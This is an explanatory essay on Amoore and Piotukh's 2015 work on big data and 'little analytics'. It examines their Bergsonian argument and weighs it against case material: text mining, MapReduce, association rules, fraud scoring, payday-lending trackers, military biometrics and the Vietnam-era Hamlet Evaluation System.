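# Louise Amoore and Volha Piotukh on big data and "little analytics"

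## What the paper and the book are about

"Little analytics" is a term from the social sciences for the algorithms that select, cut up and recombine data so that a person can notice something in them and act on it. Examples include a program that flags one card payment in a million as likely fraud and one that picks out a single air passenger for a second look. Louise Amoore and Volha Piotukh (2015) introduced the term in *Life beyond big data*, an article in the journal *Economy and Society*. They argued that such programs do more than the quantity of data to shape how companies and states now govern people. "Govern" has a wide sense in this literature, so a bank that sets a credit limit governs its customers, much as a border agency governs travellers. Amoore and Piotukh also edited *Algorithmic Life*, which Routledge published in December 2015. Its ten chapters by other scholars examine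 particular calculating devices, including the location app Foursquare and the computers of the Vietnam War.

### Two authors and a year of fieldwork

Amoore is a political geographer at Durham University who studies borders, biometrics and security. Her earlier book *The Politics of Possibility* (2013) traced how state security moved from calculating statistical probabilities to acting on possibilities that algorithms find, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Louise Amoore*. She now directs that centre, which Durham University launched in 2025 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for ten years of research on how people live with AI and machine learning. Piotukh took her doctorate in politics at Leeds and joined Amoore at Durham as a postdoctoral researcher. Her book on humanitarian action, which draws on Michel Foucault, came out in 2015, the same year as the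 article.

Amoore and Piotukh worked together on Securing against Future Events, a project Amoore led on a research-council fellowship between 2012 and 2015. The project was about how inferences about the future become grounds for security measures in the present. This is why the article often discusses airports and intelligence agencies, even though it is largely about commercial software.

For the article, Amoore and Piotukh spent 2013 observing events held by the data analytics industry and intergovernmental bodies, and interviewing software engineers, analytics consultants and data scientists. In June they attended a London event for Spotfire, the software company Tibco's analytics product, and six days later a set of "how to" workshops by Tibco's competitor SAS. At one crowded workshop, an analyst showed how a user who cannot program might segment data, rejoin them and draw some insight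 from the result. The bibliography lists two interviews, one with a business intelligence analyst in London and one with a representative of a large analytics company in Brussels. The representative said the company licensed its software to firms for detecting fraud and to governments for counter-terrorism. He did not know what the governments did with it, "because that would be classified".

Fieldwork of this kind is good evidence of how the people who build and sell analytics understand their products. It is much weaker evidence of what a bank or a police force does with the output, and the Brussels answer illustrates why. When the authors write about intelligence agencies, they have to reason from public documents and from commercial tools they suppose are similar.

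### The thesis

While Amoore and Piotukh were doing this work, public discussion of data was divided between enthusiasm and alarm. Officials and consultants called big data a "goldmine" and a "new oil", and the usual definition listed four Vs: volume, variety, velocity and veracity. The head of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council welcomed the "sheer volume" of data as a resource for better policy. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed programmes through which the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, intercepted communications in bulk, and legislators and journalists began to argue about mass surveillance. Enthusiasts and critics both assumed that the main thing to discuss was how much data somebody had.

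Amoore and Piotukh think both sides were looking at the wrong object. They argue that the analytics that make big data perceptible matter more than its scale, both for what people can know and for how institutions govern. They borrow an image from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who remarked that the giant in a story need not be a more powerful character than the dwarf. Here big data is the giant, and the analytics are the dwarf without which nobody could see it.

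In a hypothetical example, a bank holds ten million card payments from last month, which no employee will ever read. A program scores them and sends forty to the fraud desk, which phones the customers. The desk might well call the same forty people if the bank doubled its archive, but it would call forty different people if the bank changed the scoring rule, even with no new payments.

For Amoore and Piotukh, big data is more than a larger volume of data and faster machines, though they grant that size has effects. Large and mixed collections strain the relational database, which arranges data in rows and columns and for which engineers designed the standard query language SQL in the 1970s. Such collections also exceed what a human reader can make sense of. These effects make the selecting software indispensable. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, whom they cite, likewise observes that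 when data are too vast to comprehend, algorithms make them tractable by making them searchable.

Amoore and Piotukh's thesis rules out treating the amount of data collected as a sufficient description of what happens to the people in it. They do not argue that mass collection is the main danger. They observe that after Snowden, the argument over "mass surveillance" dwelt on the interception and storage of communications, and hardly anyone asked how an analyst gets from bulk records to one person of interest. This does not make collection harmless. They hold that analytics need the mass of data to establish what is interesting at all, so a critic of bulk collection could reply that cutting off the supply would stop the analysis too.

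Amoore and Piotukh softened some of these claims before publication. In the abstract of the accepted manuscript, they wrote that knowledge discovery, meaning the use of algorithms to generate patterns from data without a hypothesis chosen beforehand, gives "the capacity" to derive a person or thing of interest from clusters that no human could read. In the published abstract, it gives "some capacity". They also changed "perceptible" to "comprehensible" in describing what big data would not be without analytics, and attributed the transformation of analysis to the "use" of analytics engines rather than their "invention". The later wording is easier to defend. A vendor's demonstration can show that software finds some patterns, but not that it has a general power to find the people who matter, and analytics engines change government only once someone uses them.

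### Hacking's printed numbers

People were collecting large quantities of data about each other long before today, so any claim that the present breaks with the past has to compare it with an earlier period. Amoore and Piotukh take theirs from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In his 1982 essay *Biopower and the Avalanche of Printed Numbers*, Hacking dated the first great flood of such data to the years from 1820 to 1840, when European bureaucracies began to print tables on crime, suicide, madness, schooling and disease. He estimated that the printing of numbers grew exponentially in those two decades, while the printing of words grew only linearly.

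According to Amoore and Piotukh, nineteenth-century statisticians first decided what was interesting, such as a crime rate, the rate of infant mortality or the probability of suicide, and then counted and calculated accordingly. Knowledge discovery reverses the order. They cite Rakesh Agrawal, a leading researcher in data mining, who recalled in an interview that analysts used to form a hypothesis, test it and start over. Once databases had grown large enough, algorithms would generate all the rules and people would then debate which of them were valuable. For example, a Paris official in 1830 might have asked whether suicides rise in summer, whereas a bank's software today might search every transaction without a specific question and find that customers who join a gym in January tend to close their accounts by June. Only then would anyone consider whether the bank should act on it.

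One of Hacking's own stories strongly supports this. In 1825 a House of Commons committee was trying to work out what workers' mutual insurance clubs should charge their members, and asked John Finlaison, chief actuary at the National Debt Office, about the average occurrence of sickness. Finlaison replied that death followed a known law of nature but sickness did not, and he was inclined to dismiss Scottish figures that suggested otherwise. By 1837 the statistician William Farr was routinely publishing laws of sickness. Farr did not always need new data. The East India Company had for years kept ledgers of the days each of its London labourers missed through illness, but no one had thought of using them until the question made sense.

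Other evidence fits less well, because people in the nineteenth century also collected data before they had questions to ask of it. In a passage from his later book *The Taming of Chance*, quoted in the essay *Ian Hacking on chance as worldview* (2013), Hacking wrote that by 1830 innumerable regularities in crime and suicide "seemed visible to the naked eye", and that no one would have imagined them without the avalanche of public tables. People saw these patterns in the tables before anyone had looked for them. Hacking also described Swedish pastors who gathered excellent population figures for the sake of having them, and French officials who matched crime rates with the schooling of army conscripts and by 1833 had a great deal of useless information.

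The contrast does hold in a narrower form, for categories. "Counting is hungry for categories", Hacking wrote. A clerk cannot count repeat offenders until someone has defined the class, and such classes tend to become fixed. The World Health Organization's list of diseases, for example, descends from the one Farr devised for death certificates. Software for knowledge discovery can group people who share no such class, only a run of correlated entries. Even so, somebody had to decide that the record should hold a postcode and a type of shop, and Amoore and Piotukh themselves concede that data which engineers call "unstructured" always have a structure already. They add in a note that they mean only to set two moments side by side, not to trace a continuous history of data collection. Read that way, the comparison works, but it shows a change in where the candidate patterns come from, which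 is less than the "significant break" they announce in their abstract.

### Bergson on what perception leaves out

Amoore and Piotukh take the idea that noticing means leaving things out from the French philosopher Henri Bergson. In *Matter and Memory* (1896), Bergson argued that perception works by subtraction, and he attacked the common picture of it as a photograph that the sense organs take and the brain develops. In his account, every material thing acts on every other with all its parts at once. A living body is different because it can hesitate between several actions. Influences that make no difference to what it might do pass straight through it. Those that do make a difference are reflected back, like light from a surface, and this reflected portion is what the creature perceives. A perception therefore holds less than the thing perceived, and it results from "the discarding of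 what has no interest for our needs". A driver looking for a parking space, for example, sees the gaps between cars but barely registers the pharmacy sign that someone on the same street with a prescription to fill would notice.

Bergson therefore thought that philosophers should ask what limits perception instead of how it arises. Amoore and Piotukh apply this question to software. They ask why, of all the payments or posts that went in, these particular few reach an analyst's screen, and what the program discarded.

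Amoore and Piotukh call analytics "instruments of perception", but they write that data analytics are not analogous to Bergson's accounts of the faculties of perception, and that the two are alike only in bringing something to attention so that action can follow. This difference deserves more than the one sentence they give it. In Bergson's account, the body's own needs determine what is selected. A fraud program has no needs, and the bank that bought it and the engineers who set it up decide what counts as interesting, so asking what the software leaves out also requires asking whose purposes it serves.

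If all perception discards most of the world, a complaint against analytics has to concern what in particular goes missing. To make that complaint, Amoore and Piotukh use two more of Bergson's ideas, which reached them largely through Gilles Deleuze. Deleuze's *Bergsonism* (1966) brought Bergson back into fashion after decades of neglect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Bergson* (2004) recounts.

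One is duration, Bergson's word for time as people live it, which is continuous and can't be divided into separate instants. For someone waiting twenty minutes for a late train, the minutes are not equal. Irritation from the fifth carries into the tenth, and by the fifteenth the whole evening looks different. The station's log has only two entries, the scheduled time and the actual time, and the delay is the distance between them.

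The other is the distinction between differences in degree and differences in kind. Two parking fines of £20 and £40 differ in degree, because they lie on one scale. A £20 fine and £20 sent to a nephew for his birthday differ in kind, yet on a bank statement they are the same amount. Deleuze joined the two ideas: duration carries all the differences in kind, and space, being uniform, can present only differences of degree. Amoore and Piotukh's charge is that analytics do to lives roughly what the statement does to the birthday present. They turn moments into points at measurable distances from one another, and qualities into scores. (One sentence in the middle of the manuscript has the substitution the wrong way round; the conclusion puts it correctly.)

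The charge that duration is lost does not follow from Bergson's account of perception. In the opening chapter of *Matter and Memory*, the source of most of Amoore and Piotukh's quotations on subtraction, Bergson argues that a thing differs only in degree from the same thing consciously perceived. Ansell-Pearson reads him the same way in *Bergson*. Bergson also leaves memory out of that chapter to study a simplified creature absorbed in the present, and promises to bring memory back later. A critic therefore needs separate evidence that a given program left out something about the timing or quality of a life, and that including it would have changed the decision.

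The paper's method also comes from Bergson. He mocked philosophers who begin with a material world, dismiss it, and then produce a mental picture of it "as by a magician's wand". He advised them to "follow the process to the end" instead. Amoore and Piotukh present this passage as a description of perception itself, although Bergson was criticising theorists. His criticism would have suited their argument better, since a vendor who promises that an algorithm will produce insight if given enough data skips the middle steps in much the same way. To recover those steps, Amoore and Piotukh follow data through ingestion, which draws material of many kinds into one system; partitioning, which splits it up and rejoins the results; and memory, in which software uses selected past events to score what may happen next.

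## How analytic software decides what to notice

### Ingestion

In 2013, data analysts often said they "ingested" data, where an earlier generation had collected it. Amoore and Piotukh trace the word to IBM papers of 2004 and 2005 on web architecture and smart surveillance. Collecting data had usually meant filling in a table with predefined columns. An ingesting system takes in emails, photographs, audio and location records as they come, and its operators make them comparable afterwards. Much of this work is joining records. If a phone number in a message also appears in a customer database, the software can attach the message to that customer directly. If two sources share no such identifier, it has to estimate the link, for instance by correlating text from a Twitter account with tagged faces on Facebook. Vendors competed on how many kinds of data their products could handle. Tibco's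 Spotfire could supposedly analyse 30 types at once, and IBM advertised a text product that handled 150 formats.

The main case in the paper is a drug company that Amoore and Piotukh call Alpharm. It made one of the two drugs that most people with epilepsy in Britain took, and wanted to understand why patients were moving to the other. Its analysts gathered public posts from Twitter and an online epilepsy support network, and processed them with programs written in R, a statistical programming language. They hoped to learn how patients used music, sport or alcohol to cope, and whose opinions were influential in the network. They did not expect a survey of patients or doctors to reveal this.

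Programs of this kind first split each sentence into tokens, which are single words, numbers or symbols. They delete "stop words", such as "the", "and" and most prepositions, because they are common and seem to carry little information. They also remove punctuation and capital letters. Then they reduce the remaining words to their stems, so that "thinks", "thinkers" and "thinking" all become "think". Alpharm's analysts ran a network analysis on the result, treating words as points and connecting those that often appeared together. They were looking for links such as those between a brand name and a side effect, or between panic and an event in a patient's life.

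Suppose one patient writes "I am afraid of the new tablets" and another writes "I am not afraid of the new tablets". If the stop list contains "I", "am", "of", "the" and "not", both sentences come out as *afraid, new, tablet*, and the software counts the second patient as afraid too. Some general-purpose stop lists for English do contain "not", but an analyst interested in feelings can prevent this error by taking "not" off the list or joining it to the next word as a single token, "not_afraid".

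Removing words like "after" does subtler damage. "My seizures stopped after I changed tablets" is a reason to switch drugs, but "I changed tablets after my seizures stopped" is not. Without "my", "I" and "after", both sentences contain the same four stems, and a program that only counts which words occur together will record the same links for each. This loses the order of events, which bears directly on what Alpharm wanted to know. The example supports Amoore and Piotukh's complaint about lost time, which they take from Bergson, better than anything they quote from him.

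Amoore and Piotukh go further and call this pruning "intrinsic and necessary to the capacity of analytics to read at all". That is too strong, since a program can keep word order by using more computing power, and current language models use "not" and "after" in context. But it fairly describes the usual tools of 2013. Amoore and Piotukh do not report what Alpharm's analysis found or what the company did about it, so the harm in this case is inferred from the method.

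Amoore and Piotukh reject the slogan "n=all" for the same reason. In statistics, n is the number of cases in a sample, and the slogan means that analysts no longer need samples because they have everybody. Many people with epilepsy never post about it, but Amoore and Piotukh's objection would hold even if every patient posted daily. They draw a comparison from Bergson, who observed that hydrochloric acid always acts in the same way on carbonate of lime, whether the lime comes from marble or chalk. Text software likewise takes up only stems and counts from what people write. More posts add more stems and counts, so n can grow forever without becoming "all".

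A census or a doctor's notes would also fail this test, and few people would fault them for it. The objection is persuasive against anyone who promises completeness, as Alpharm's analysts did when they spoke of building a "whole picture" of patients' moods, families and medication.

### Partitioning

Once a company has more data than one machine can handle, it has to divide the work. In *MapReduce*, the Google engineers Dean and Ghemawat (2004) described a way to do this, which spread well beyond Google through the free software Hadoop. A programmer writes only two functions. The map function reads a record and emits key-value pairs. The reduce function receives all the values that share a key and merges them. The framework cuts the input into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes, assigns them to idle machines, sorts the pairs so that identical keys end up together, and repeats the work of any machine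 that breaks down.

Counting words is the standard example. Suppose three machines each hold a share of the epilepsy posts. For each occurrence of "tablet", the map function emits the pair ("tablet", 1). The first machine produces 400 such pairs, the second 250 and the third 350. The reduce function adds up the ones and returns 1,000.

Amoore and Piotukh place great weight on how analytic software divides data. They correctly point out that a framework such as MapReduce may split a text file at an arbitrary byte instead of at a chapter or a sentence. They also argue that analytics subdivide data "such that no original whole could ever meaningfully be reassembled", and that this partitioning is political because it defines the threshold at which somebody becomes perceptible.

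The engineering doesn't support this. If the two functions always give the same output for the same input, as the vast majority at Google did, Dean and Ghemawat guarantee that the distributed run produces exactly what a single uninterrupted run would have. The total for "tablet" is 1,000 whether the program runs on one machine, three, or three thousand. The division into pieces therefore doesn't affect the result, and any selection comes from the functions. One of the sample programs in their paper summarises the vocabulary of a website, and its reduce function discards infrequent terms. That is the kind of threshold Amoore and Piotukh have in mind, but a programmer put it there, and it would work identically without MapReduce.

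Amoore and Piotukh also misapply the term "fault tolerant", which they connect in their conclusion with a dream of governing without error. For Dean and Ghemawat, it means that a job finishes even when computers fail, and a fault-tolerant program can still apply a foolish rule. During one job, maintenance work repeatedly cut off groups of 80 machines for several minutes, and the job still finished.

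### Rules, and which of them are interesting

The programs people run on MapReduce do the selecting that Amoore and Piotukh credit to MapReduce itself. Their main example, association rule mining, predates the framework by eleven years. Bar-code scanners had let shops store the contents of each basket instead of only total sales. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, by Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami at IBM (1993), showed how to search such records for association rules. A rule might be that 90% of the transactions that include bread and butter also include milk.

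Two numbers describe a rule of the form "x, therefore probably y". Support is the share of all transactions that contain both x and y. Confidence is the share of the transactions containing x that also contain y. The user chooses a minimum support, and the program finds every combination of items that reaches it. A shop with 1,000 products has 2 to the power of 1,000 possible combinations, far too many to count, but the program can rule out most of them without counting them. If hardly any baskets contain both bread and caviar, baskets with bread, caviar and mustard must be at least as rare. The program then uses the remaining combinations to form rules, divides the support for x and y together by the support for x to get each rule's confidence, and keeps the rules whose confidence is high enough.

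Amoore and Piotukh illustrate this with an online shop. Of the customers who buy a certain novel, x, 24% also buy a certain music download, y, and 5% of all transactions contain both. (They count customers in one figure and transactions in the other. The example works only if both refer to transactions.) These two figures fix a third, the share of transactions that contain the novel:

support of x = support of x and y ÷ confidence = 0.05 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.21

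In 100,000 transactions, then, about 20,800 include the novel, and 5,000 of those also include the download. A fifth of all orders is unrealistically high for one title, but the numbers are only meant to illustrate the arithmetic.

To judge whether the rule is worth knowing, an analyst needs its support and confidence, and also how often people buy the music download anyway. Dividing the confidence by this overall frequency gives a measure called lift. If 8% of all transactions contain the download, the lift is 0.24 ÷ 0.08 = 3, so someone who buys the novel is three times as likely as the average customer to buy the download. If the overall figure is 24%, the lift is 1, and knowing that someone bought the novel doesn't help the shop predict whether they will buy the download. If it is 40%, the lift is 0.6, and buyers of the novel are less likely than average to buy the download, even though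 the rule's support and confidence are the same in all three cases.

High confidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 80% of all baskets contain milk, but only 72% of baskets with bread do. The rule that bread predicts milk then has a confidence of 72% but a lift of 0.9, so a customer with bread is slightly less likely than average to have milk. Amoore and Piotukh know that strong rules can be dull, and mention bread and milk themselves. They also cite earlier computer scientists who found that a search at reasonable settings could return hundreds of thousands of rules, many of them redundant or obvious, so somebody had to prune the list.

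Human choices therefore enter at several points in a process that vendors described as letting the data speak. People choose the minimum support, which Agrawal and colleagues justify partly "for business reasons", and the measure that ranks the results. From the start, knowledge discovery also included old-fashioned questioning. Users who wanted to sell more Diet Coke, for example, could tell the program in advance to find only rules that end in it.

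### Thresholds at the border

Amoore and Piotukh call the settings for support and confidence "highly significant political boundaries for our times". A risk score can illustrate their idea of a threshold of perceptibility. If software scored every passenger on a day's flights from 0 to 100, a cut-off of 90 might show officers 40 names, and a cut-off of 80 might show them 600. Lowering the cut-off would make another 560 people visible to the border agency as people to question, even though none of them had done anything different.

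This idea is useful, and it doesn't depend on association rules. The minimum support used to find such rules suits supermarkets much better than borders, because a shop is interested in what many customers do, while an agency looking for terrorists is interested in something extremely rare. If 20 conspirators among ten million passengers share some pattern of bookings, its support is 0.0002%, and a minimum of 5% would discard any pattern shared by fewer than 500,000 people. Lowering the minimum far enough to keep the conspirators' pattern would also admit every pattern that any 20 travellers happen to share. Agencies therefore need something else to guide the search, such as known cases, rules written by officers or a list of names.

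Amoore and Piotukh next discuss a list of names. In a 2005 design for the US Transportation Security Administration, computer scientists proposed comparing airlines' passenger records with government watchlists while both stayed encrypted. The technique goes back to *Information Sharing Across Private Databases*, by Agrawal, Evfimievski and Srikant at IBM, which aimed to let two organisations query each other's data and learn nothing beyond the answer.

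Roughly, the airline scrambles each name with a secret key, and the agency does the same to its own list with its own key. They exchange lists, and each scrambles the other's entries a second time. The encryption gives the same result whichever key is used first, so a name on both lists ends up as the same string of characters, while the rest stay unreadable. The agency learns which of its suspects are flying but not the names of the other passengers.

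Amoore and Piotukh say such a system sets the threshold at which persons of interest come to attention. But an exact match has no score to adjust, because a name is either on both lists or it isn't. The decision that mattered came earlier, when an official added the name to the watchlist. They are more convincing when they observe that the design lets a state act on a few records while leaving the larger set they came from out of sight. They add that they can't tell whether the intelligence programmes Snowden exposed used anything similar.

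### The CIA's hundred terabytes

One of the leaked slides on PRISM, a National Security Agency programme, shows a step labelled "scissors" that sorts data by type. Its workings are secret, so Amoore and Piotukh looked for a public document that might show how an intelligence agency divides data, and found one in a dispute over a CIA contract. In February 2013 the CIA chose Amazon over IBM to build a copy of Amazon's commercial cloud for the US intelligence agencies, for up to $600 million over four years. IBM complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts.

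Bidders for a CIA contract had to price six hypothetical orders. According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the fifth called for MapReduce on a cluster large enough to process 100 terabytes, running at 100% utilization. Amazon priced analysis that ran all year, while IBM priced batches of 100 terabytes. Amoore and Piotukh read this as a clash between two ways of knowing. They liken IBM's bid to a social scientist drawing a sample, whereas in Amazon's the data kept flowing and people continually moved between the sample and the whole. They suggest Amazon's approach better met what the CIA wanted.

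According to the case records, IBM's first bid priced a full year of processing, as its competitors' bids did, and only its final offer switched to a single run per order. GAO upheld the complaint in June, finding that the CIA couldn't tell how many runs Amazon's price covered and had relaxed an anti-virus clause for Amazon alone.

Amoore and Piotukh end their account there, but Amazon sued and won in October. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Wheeler (2013) concluded that IBM had changed its price as a tactic, to gain an advantage if the CIA accepted the low figure and grounds for a protest if the CIA corrected it. IBM strongly disputed this. It asked the court to halt the work while it considered an appeal, then withdrew the request. FCW's *IBM steps back from CIA deal* (2013) called an appeal unlikely, and Amazon kept the contract.

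The continuous analysis the CIA wanted was the same batch job run over and over, so little remains of the clash between sample and stream. One IBM run took 36 hours, so the CIA calculated that 243 runs would fit in a year and scaled up the price. The fifth order did not decide the competition either. Wheeler attributed IBM's defeat to a weaker proposal overall, including its failure to show that its cloud could add computing power automatically for every service. The CIA was willing to pay about $148 million for Amazon's offer, although IBM's corrected price was $94 million.

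Amoore and Piotukh correctly note that when IBM asked how many analysts would use the system, the CIA told bidders to propose "commercial best practices". This is good evidence that intelligence agencies and retailers were buying the same infrastructure. It is weaker evidence that they were looking for people in the same way, because Amazon was selling infrastructure to run the analytics, and the order left the applications and data in the agencies' hands.

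### Memory

At its London event, Tibco promoted Spotfire by promising a "two second advantage". The presenter argued that it is no use learning that a customer is unhappy after she has left the shop, or that a payment was fraudulent after the money has left the bank. Software that monitored events as they arrived and compared them with past ones would, the presenter said, give a firm time to act. Users wouldn't need to understand how the software worked, because Spotfire chose a forecasting method automatically and pop-up boxes explained what the results meant.

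The promise combined speed with prediction. Amoore and Piotukh mention the earthquake that struck Virginia in August 2011, when the first Twitter messages supposedly reached New York before the shock waves. Those messages travelled faster than the tremor, but they predicted nothing, since the ground in Virginia had already moved. Telling a shop that a customer is about to leave requires an inference from what she and others have done before, and that inference can be wrong however quickly it arrives.

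Amoore and Piotukh's example of this second kind of anticipation is ARIC (Adaptive Real-Time Individual Change Identification), a program by the British company Featurespace. In 2013 Featurespace claimed that ARIC processed over 20 million transactions a day and that customers in more than 60 countries used it against card and casino fraud, among other things. ARIC and Spotfire have both survived under new owners. Spotfire passed to Cloud Software Group in 2022, and Visa bought Featurespace in 2024.

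ARIC converts records into "features" of a person's behaviour and compares new events with that person's profile and those of similar people. It then calculates how likely the person is to commit fraud, buy something or take their custom elsewhere, and feeds the result back into the profile. Amoore and Piotukh describe ARIC as a mixture of machine learning and conventional Bayesian probability, which revises an initial estimate using new evidence.

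In a much simplified example, suppose a woman's supermarket payments average £30 and seldom differ from that by more than £10. One evening a £90 payment appears on her card. Suppose also that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that half of all fraudulent payments and one in 100 honest ones look this unusual. Among 100,000 payments there are 100 frauds, 50 of them unusual, and 99,900 honest payments, 999 of them unusual. So 50 of the 1,049 unusual payments are fraudulent, and the chance that this one is fraud is just under 5%. If she confirms that she made it, the £90 enters her profile and a similar payment next week will look a little less unusual.

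Amoore and Piotukh write that engines such as ARIC and Spotfire set out "to leave nothing in the dark and nothing undetermined". This is a reasonable description of the sales talk, but a score of 5% leaves a good deal undetermined. The calculation also doesn't set an acceptable level of error, so a bank that blocks the card has decided that itself.

They also hold that in such a system "nothing new or eventful can emerge", because it only replays the past with small corrections. Taken literally, this is false of ARIC, which is meant to pick out behaviour that departs from the past. If the woman had never spent more than £40, the program would flag the £90 because it was new.

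Amoore and Piotukh could fairly reply that ARIC registers anything new only as a deviation from an old profile. The woman's £90 might have paid for a thief's whisky or for food for her sister's children, who had just moved in. If ARIC records only amounts, both purchases are £60 above average. More features would help to separate them, if someone had thought to record the right ones. The same limit lets some new events go unnoticed. If a thief studied the woman's habits and spent £30 at her usual shop on her usual day, ARIC would have no deviation to report.

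## Nine studies of calculating devices at work

Amoore and Piotukh's article gets most of its information about analytic software from people who build or sell it. *Algorithmic Life*, the book they edited, adds studies of particular tools. Philip Roscoe, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Cultural Economy* in 2016, counted nine contributions but left out a tenth, Matthias Leese's chapter on the politics of visuality and affect.

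A calculative device is any tool that makes people or things countable and comparable. In this book the term covers Google's ranking formula, a fingerprint scanner, an Excel spreadsheet and the monthly reports that American officers filed on Vietnamese hamlets. In their introduction, Amoore and Piotukh name four effects of these devices. The devices change what people can see, reorder space and sovereignty, reorder time, and alter human subjectivity, which roughly means how people read, think and decide.

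Coleman (2016), in *Calculating Obesity, Pre-emptive Power and the Politics of Futurity*, borrows a definition from Michel Callon and Fabian Muniesa that explains what these have in common. Someone takes things out of their surroundings, puts them together in a single space, such as a spreadsheet or a shopping cart, and manipulates them there. They then extract a result, such as a sum or a ranked list, that can be passed on without the working. For instance, a fire crew with a list of streets to visit doesn't need to see the spreadsheet behind it.

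### What people can see

Google, Facebook and Twitter each sort more material than anyone could read. In the opening chapter of *Algorithmic Life*, Andreas Birkbak and Hjalmar Bang Carlsen ask what idea of a just public each ranking assumes. They reduce each algorithm to a deliberately crude rule and apply it to a small set of economics papers. The Google rule counts citations as votes and gives more weight to those from much-cited papers, so it favours authority. The Facebook rule favours personal connections, and the Twitter rule favours events that briefly unite strangers.

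Martijn van Otterlo compares algorithms to librarians who learn from readers' behaviour what is worth knowing. In a line that Roscoe quotes, van Otterlo imagines a digital librarian who no longer lets anyone in but "answers all our questions at the door", so readers can't see what else is on the shelf.

Joe Deville and Lonneke van der Velden studied payday lending, where people see even less of how the calculations work. Payday lenders make short-term, expensive loans, often to people with poor credit records or none, and their scoring methods are trade secrets. Several start-ups in this market claimed they could judge applicants from data with no obvious connection to money, such as which browser an applicant used.

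Deville and van der Velden couldn't inspect the scores, so they examined the websites using Ghostery, a browser plug-in that lists other companies' tracking programs running on a page. The Tracker Tracker, a University of Amsterdam tool, checks many sites at once against Ghostery's library of known trackers. Deville writes in *Digital Subprime*, a later account of the project, that the two began in 2013 with a pilot study of eight sites and then followed 23 for a year.

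All the sites used Google's tools for analysing visitors and carried many of the advertising trackers common in online shops. A few trackers were more specialised. Spotloan, an American lender, for a time used ThreatMetrix, a fraud-prevention product that profiles a visitor's device from details such as its screen resolution, time zone and language. Spotloan and another American lender, CashNetUSA, also used Quantcast, which offered its clients predictions of visitors' income, education and political leanings.

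The researchers also found that Wonga, then Britain's largest payday lender, showed different default loans to different visitors. Its website had two sliders for choosing the amount and length of a loan. In 2013, tests with volunteers in different places showed that the starting position of the amount slider depended on the visitor's location and browser. After someone had visited the homepage several times, the other slider started at a shorter repayment time, which made the displayed loan cheaper. Deville speculates that Wonga may have been offering smaller sums to people it considered riskier and tempting hesitant visitors with a lower price. These variations soon stopped.

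This method shows what a lender could have learned about a visitor, but not what went into the credit score. A tracker that records which advert brought a woman to the site may have no bearing on whether she gets a loan. Deville says that lenders might or might not have used the trackers' data. Roscoe is less careful and writes that the traces suggest such lenders take far more notice of customers' online activities than of traditional credit scores.

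Checking the data for accuracy wouldn't settle the matter either. Deville discusses a study by American consumer advocates, who obtained one data broker's files on 15 volunteers and found many errors. He points out that a lender mainly wants a score that predicts repayment, and partly wrong data can still produce one. Douglas Merrill, a founder of the American firm ZestFinance, said people who filled in its loan application in capital letters were riskier borrowers, but he didn't know why. If a lender turned someone down for that reason, she couldn't appeal by correcting her file, because the file would be right.

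### Space and sovereignty

Richard Nisa's chapter is about the moment soldiers capture or release someone. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used biometrics, the measurement of bodily features such as fingerprints, to separate friends from enemies. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports that the US Department of Defense tested prototypes in Afghanistan in 2002 and in Iraqi detention centres in 2003. The department eventually required fingerprints, facial photographs and DNA from all its detainees worldwide. It had not assessed the programme's likely effects on human rights beforehand.

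In Roscoe's summary, Nisa finds that biometrics made a remote technology the mediator between soldier and civilian. The soldier's job becomes gathering and circulating evidence, and calculation at a distance replaces some of his judgement. This involves sovereignty because detaining people is one of the clearest powers of a state, and here a foreign army exercised it by consulting its own records.

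When a soldier at a checkpoint scans a man's finger and finds the same print on file, the biometric match shows only that someone has recorded that print before. If the earlier print came from a bomb fragment, the soldier has good reason for suspicion, but if it came from a job application at an American base, he has none. Even if the scanner works perfectly, the label "enemy" could be wrong, because somebody attached it earlier on other evidence.

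Oliver Belcher's chapter examines a much earlier attempt by the US military to sort a population by computer, the Hamlet Evaluation System, which ran from 1967 to 1973. In October 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had asked the CIA to design a system for measuring progress in the Vietnamese countryside, where the war had no front line. Belcher describes how the system worked in a later article, *Sensing, Territory, Population*, which is based on American archives. Each month, military advisers in the districts of South Vietnam's 44 provinces rated local hamlets for security and development and attached map coordinates to their reports. The computer turned ratings of more than 11,000 hamlets into statistics and maps showing whether the government or the guerrillas of the National Liberation Front controlled each place.

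Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors". Electronic sensors could detect movement along a supply trail but not whether villagers supported the government, so the system relied on the advisers to measure that. Most of them spoke little Vietnamese, so a villager's opinion passed through a Vietnamese official or translator, then through the adviser, and then onto a numerical scale. An adviser with forty hamlets who visited ten in a month would have had to take somebody's word for the other thirty, and that person might well have wanted to report progress. According to Roscoe, Belcher concludes that the system was fed rough guesses and overoptimistic estimates and gave no meaningful advantage on the ground.

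The designers had a reason to prefer numbers. Many American advisers held racist views of the Vietnamese, and Belcher writes that statistical reporting was partly an attempt to keep such prejudice out of military intelligence. But a prejudiced officer can still give a hamlet a low rating, and the number doesn't show his reasons, which a written report might have exposed. Young (2017), in *Computing War Narratives*, writes that the system's purpose was to give US forces a narrative of progress, which may help explain why they kept it for six years.

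By 1967 a state was scoring a population by computer, updating the scores every month and using them to direct military operations and aid from a distance. This was more than forty years before the London software demonstrations that Amoore and Piotukh attended. Belcher calls the system a precursor of big data analytics and traces its machinery back to the tabulating equipment that Herman Hollerith developed for the US census of 1890.

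The system did little of what Amoore and Piotukh call knowledge discovery. Its designers decided in advance to measure security and development, and the advisers then supplied the ratings, an order of work that Amoore and Piotukh associate with the nineteenth century. Analysts could look for trends by comparing hamlets with other records that shared the same coordinates, such as air strikes, but Belcher says they never did so to the extent possible today. Government by computer score is therefore much older than big data, but officials now leave more of the search for patterns to software.

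Belcher's case also exposes a gap in the thesis that analytics matter more than the scale of the data. In Vietnam the weakest point was the officer's rating, and a more sophisticated formula would only have produced a more elaborate map of the same guesses. This doesn't contradict Amoore and Piotukh, but an account that starts with data entering the software leaves out the people who made the data, who did the most damage in this case.

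### Time

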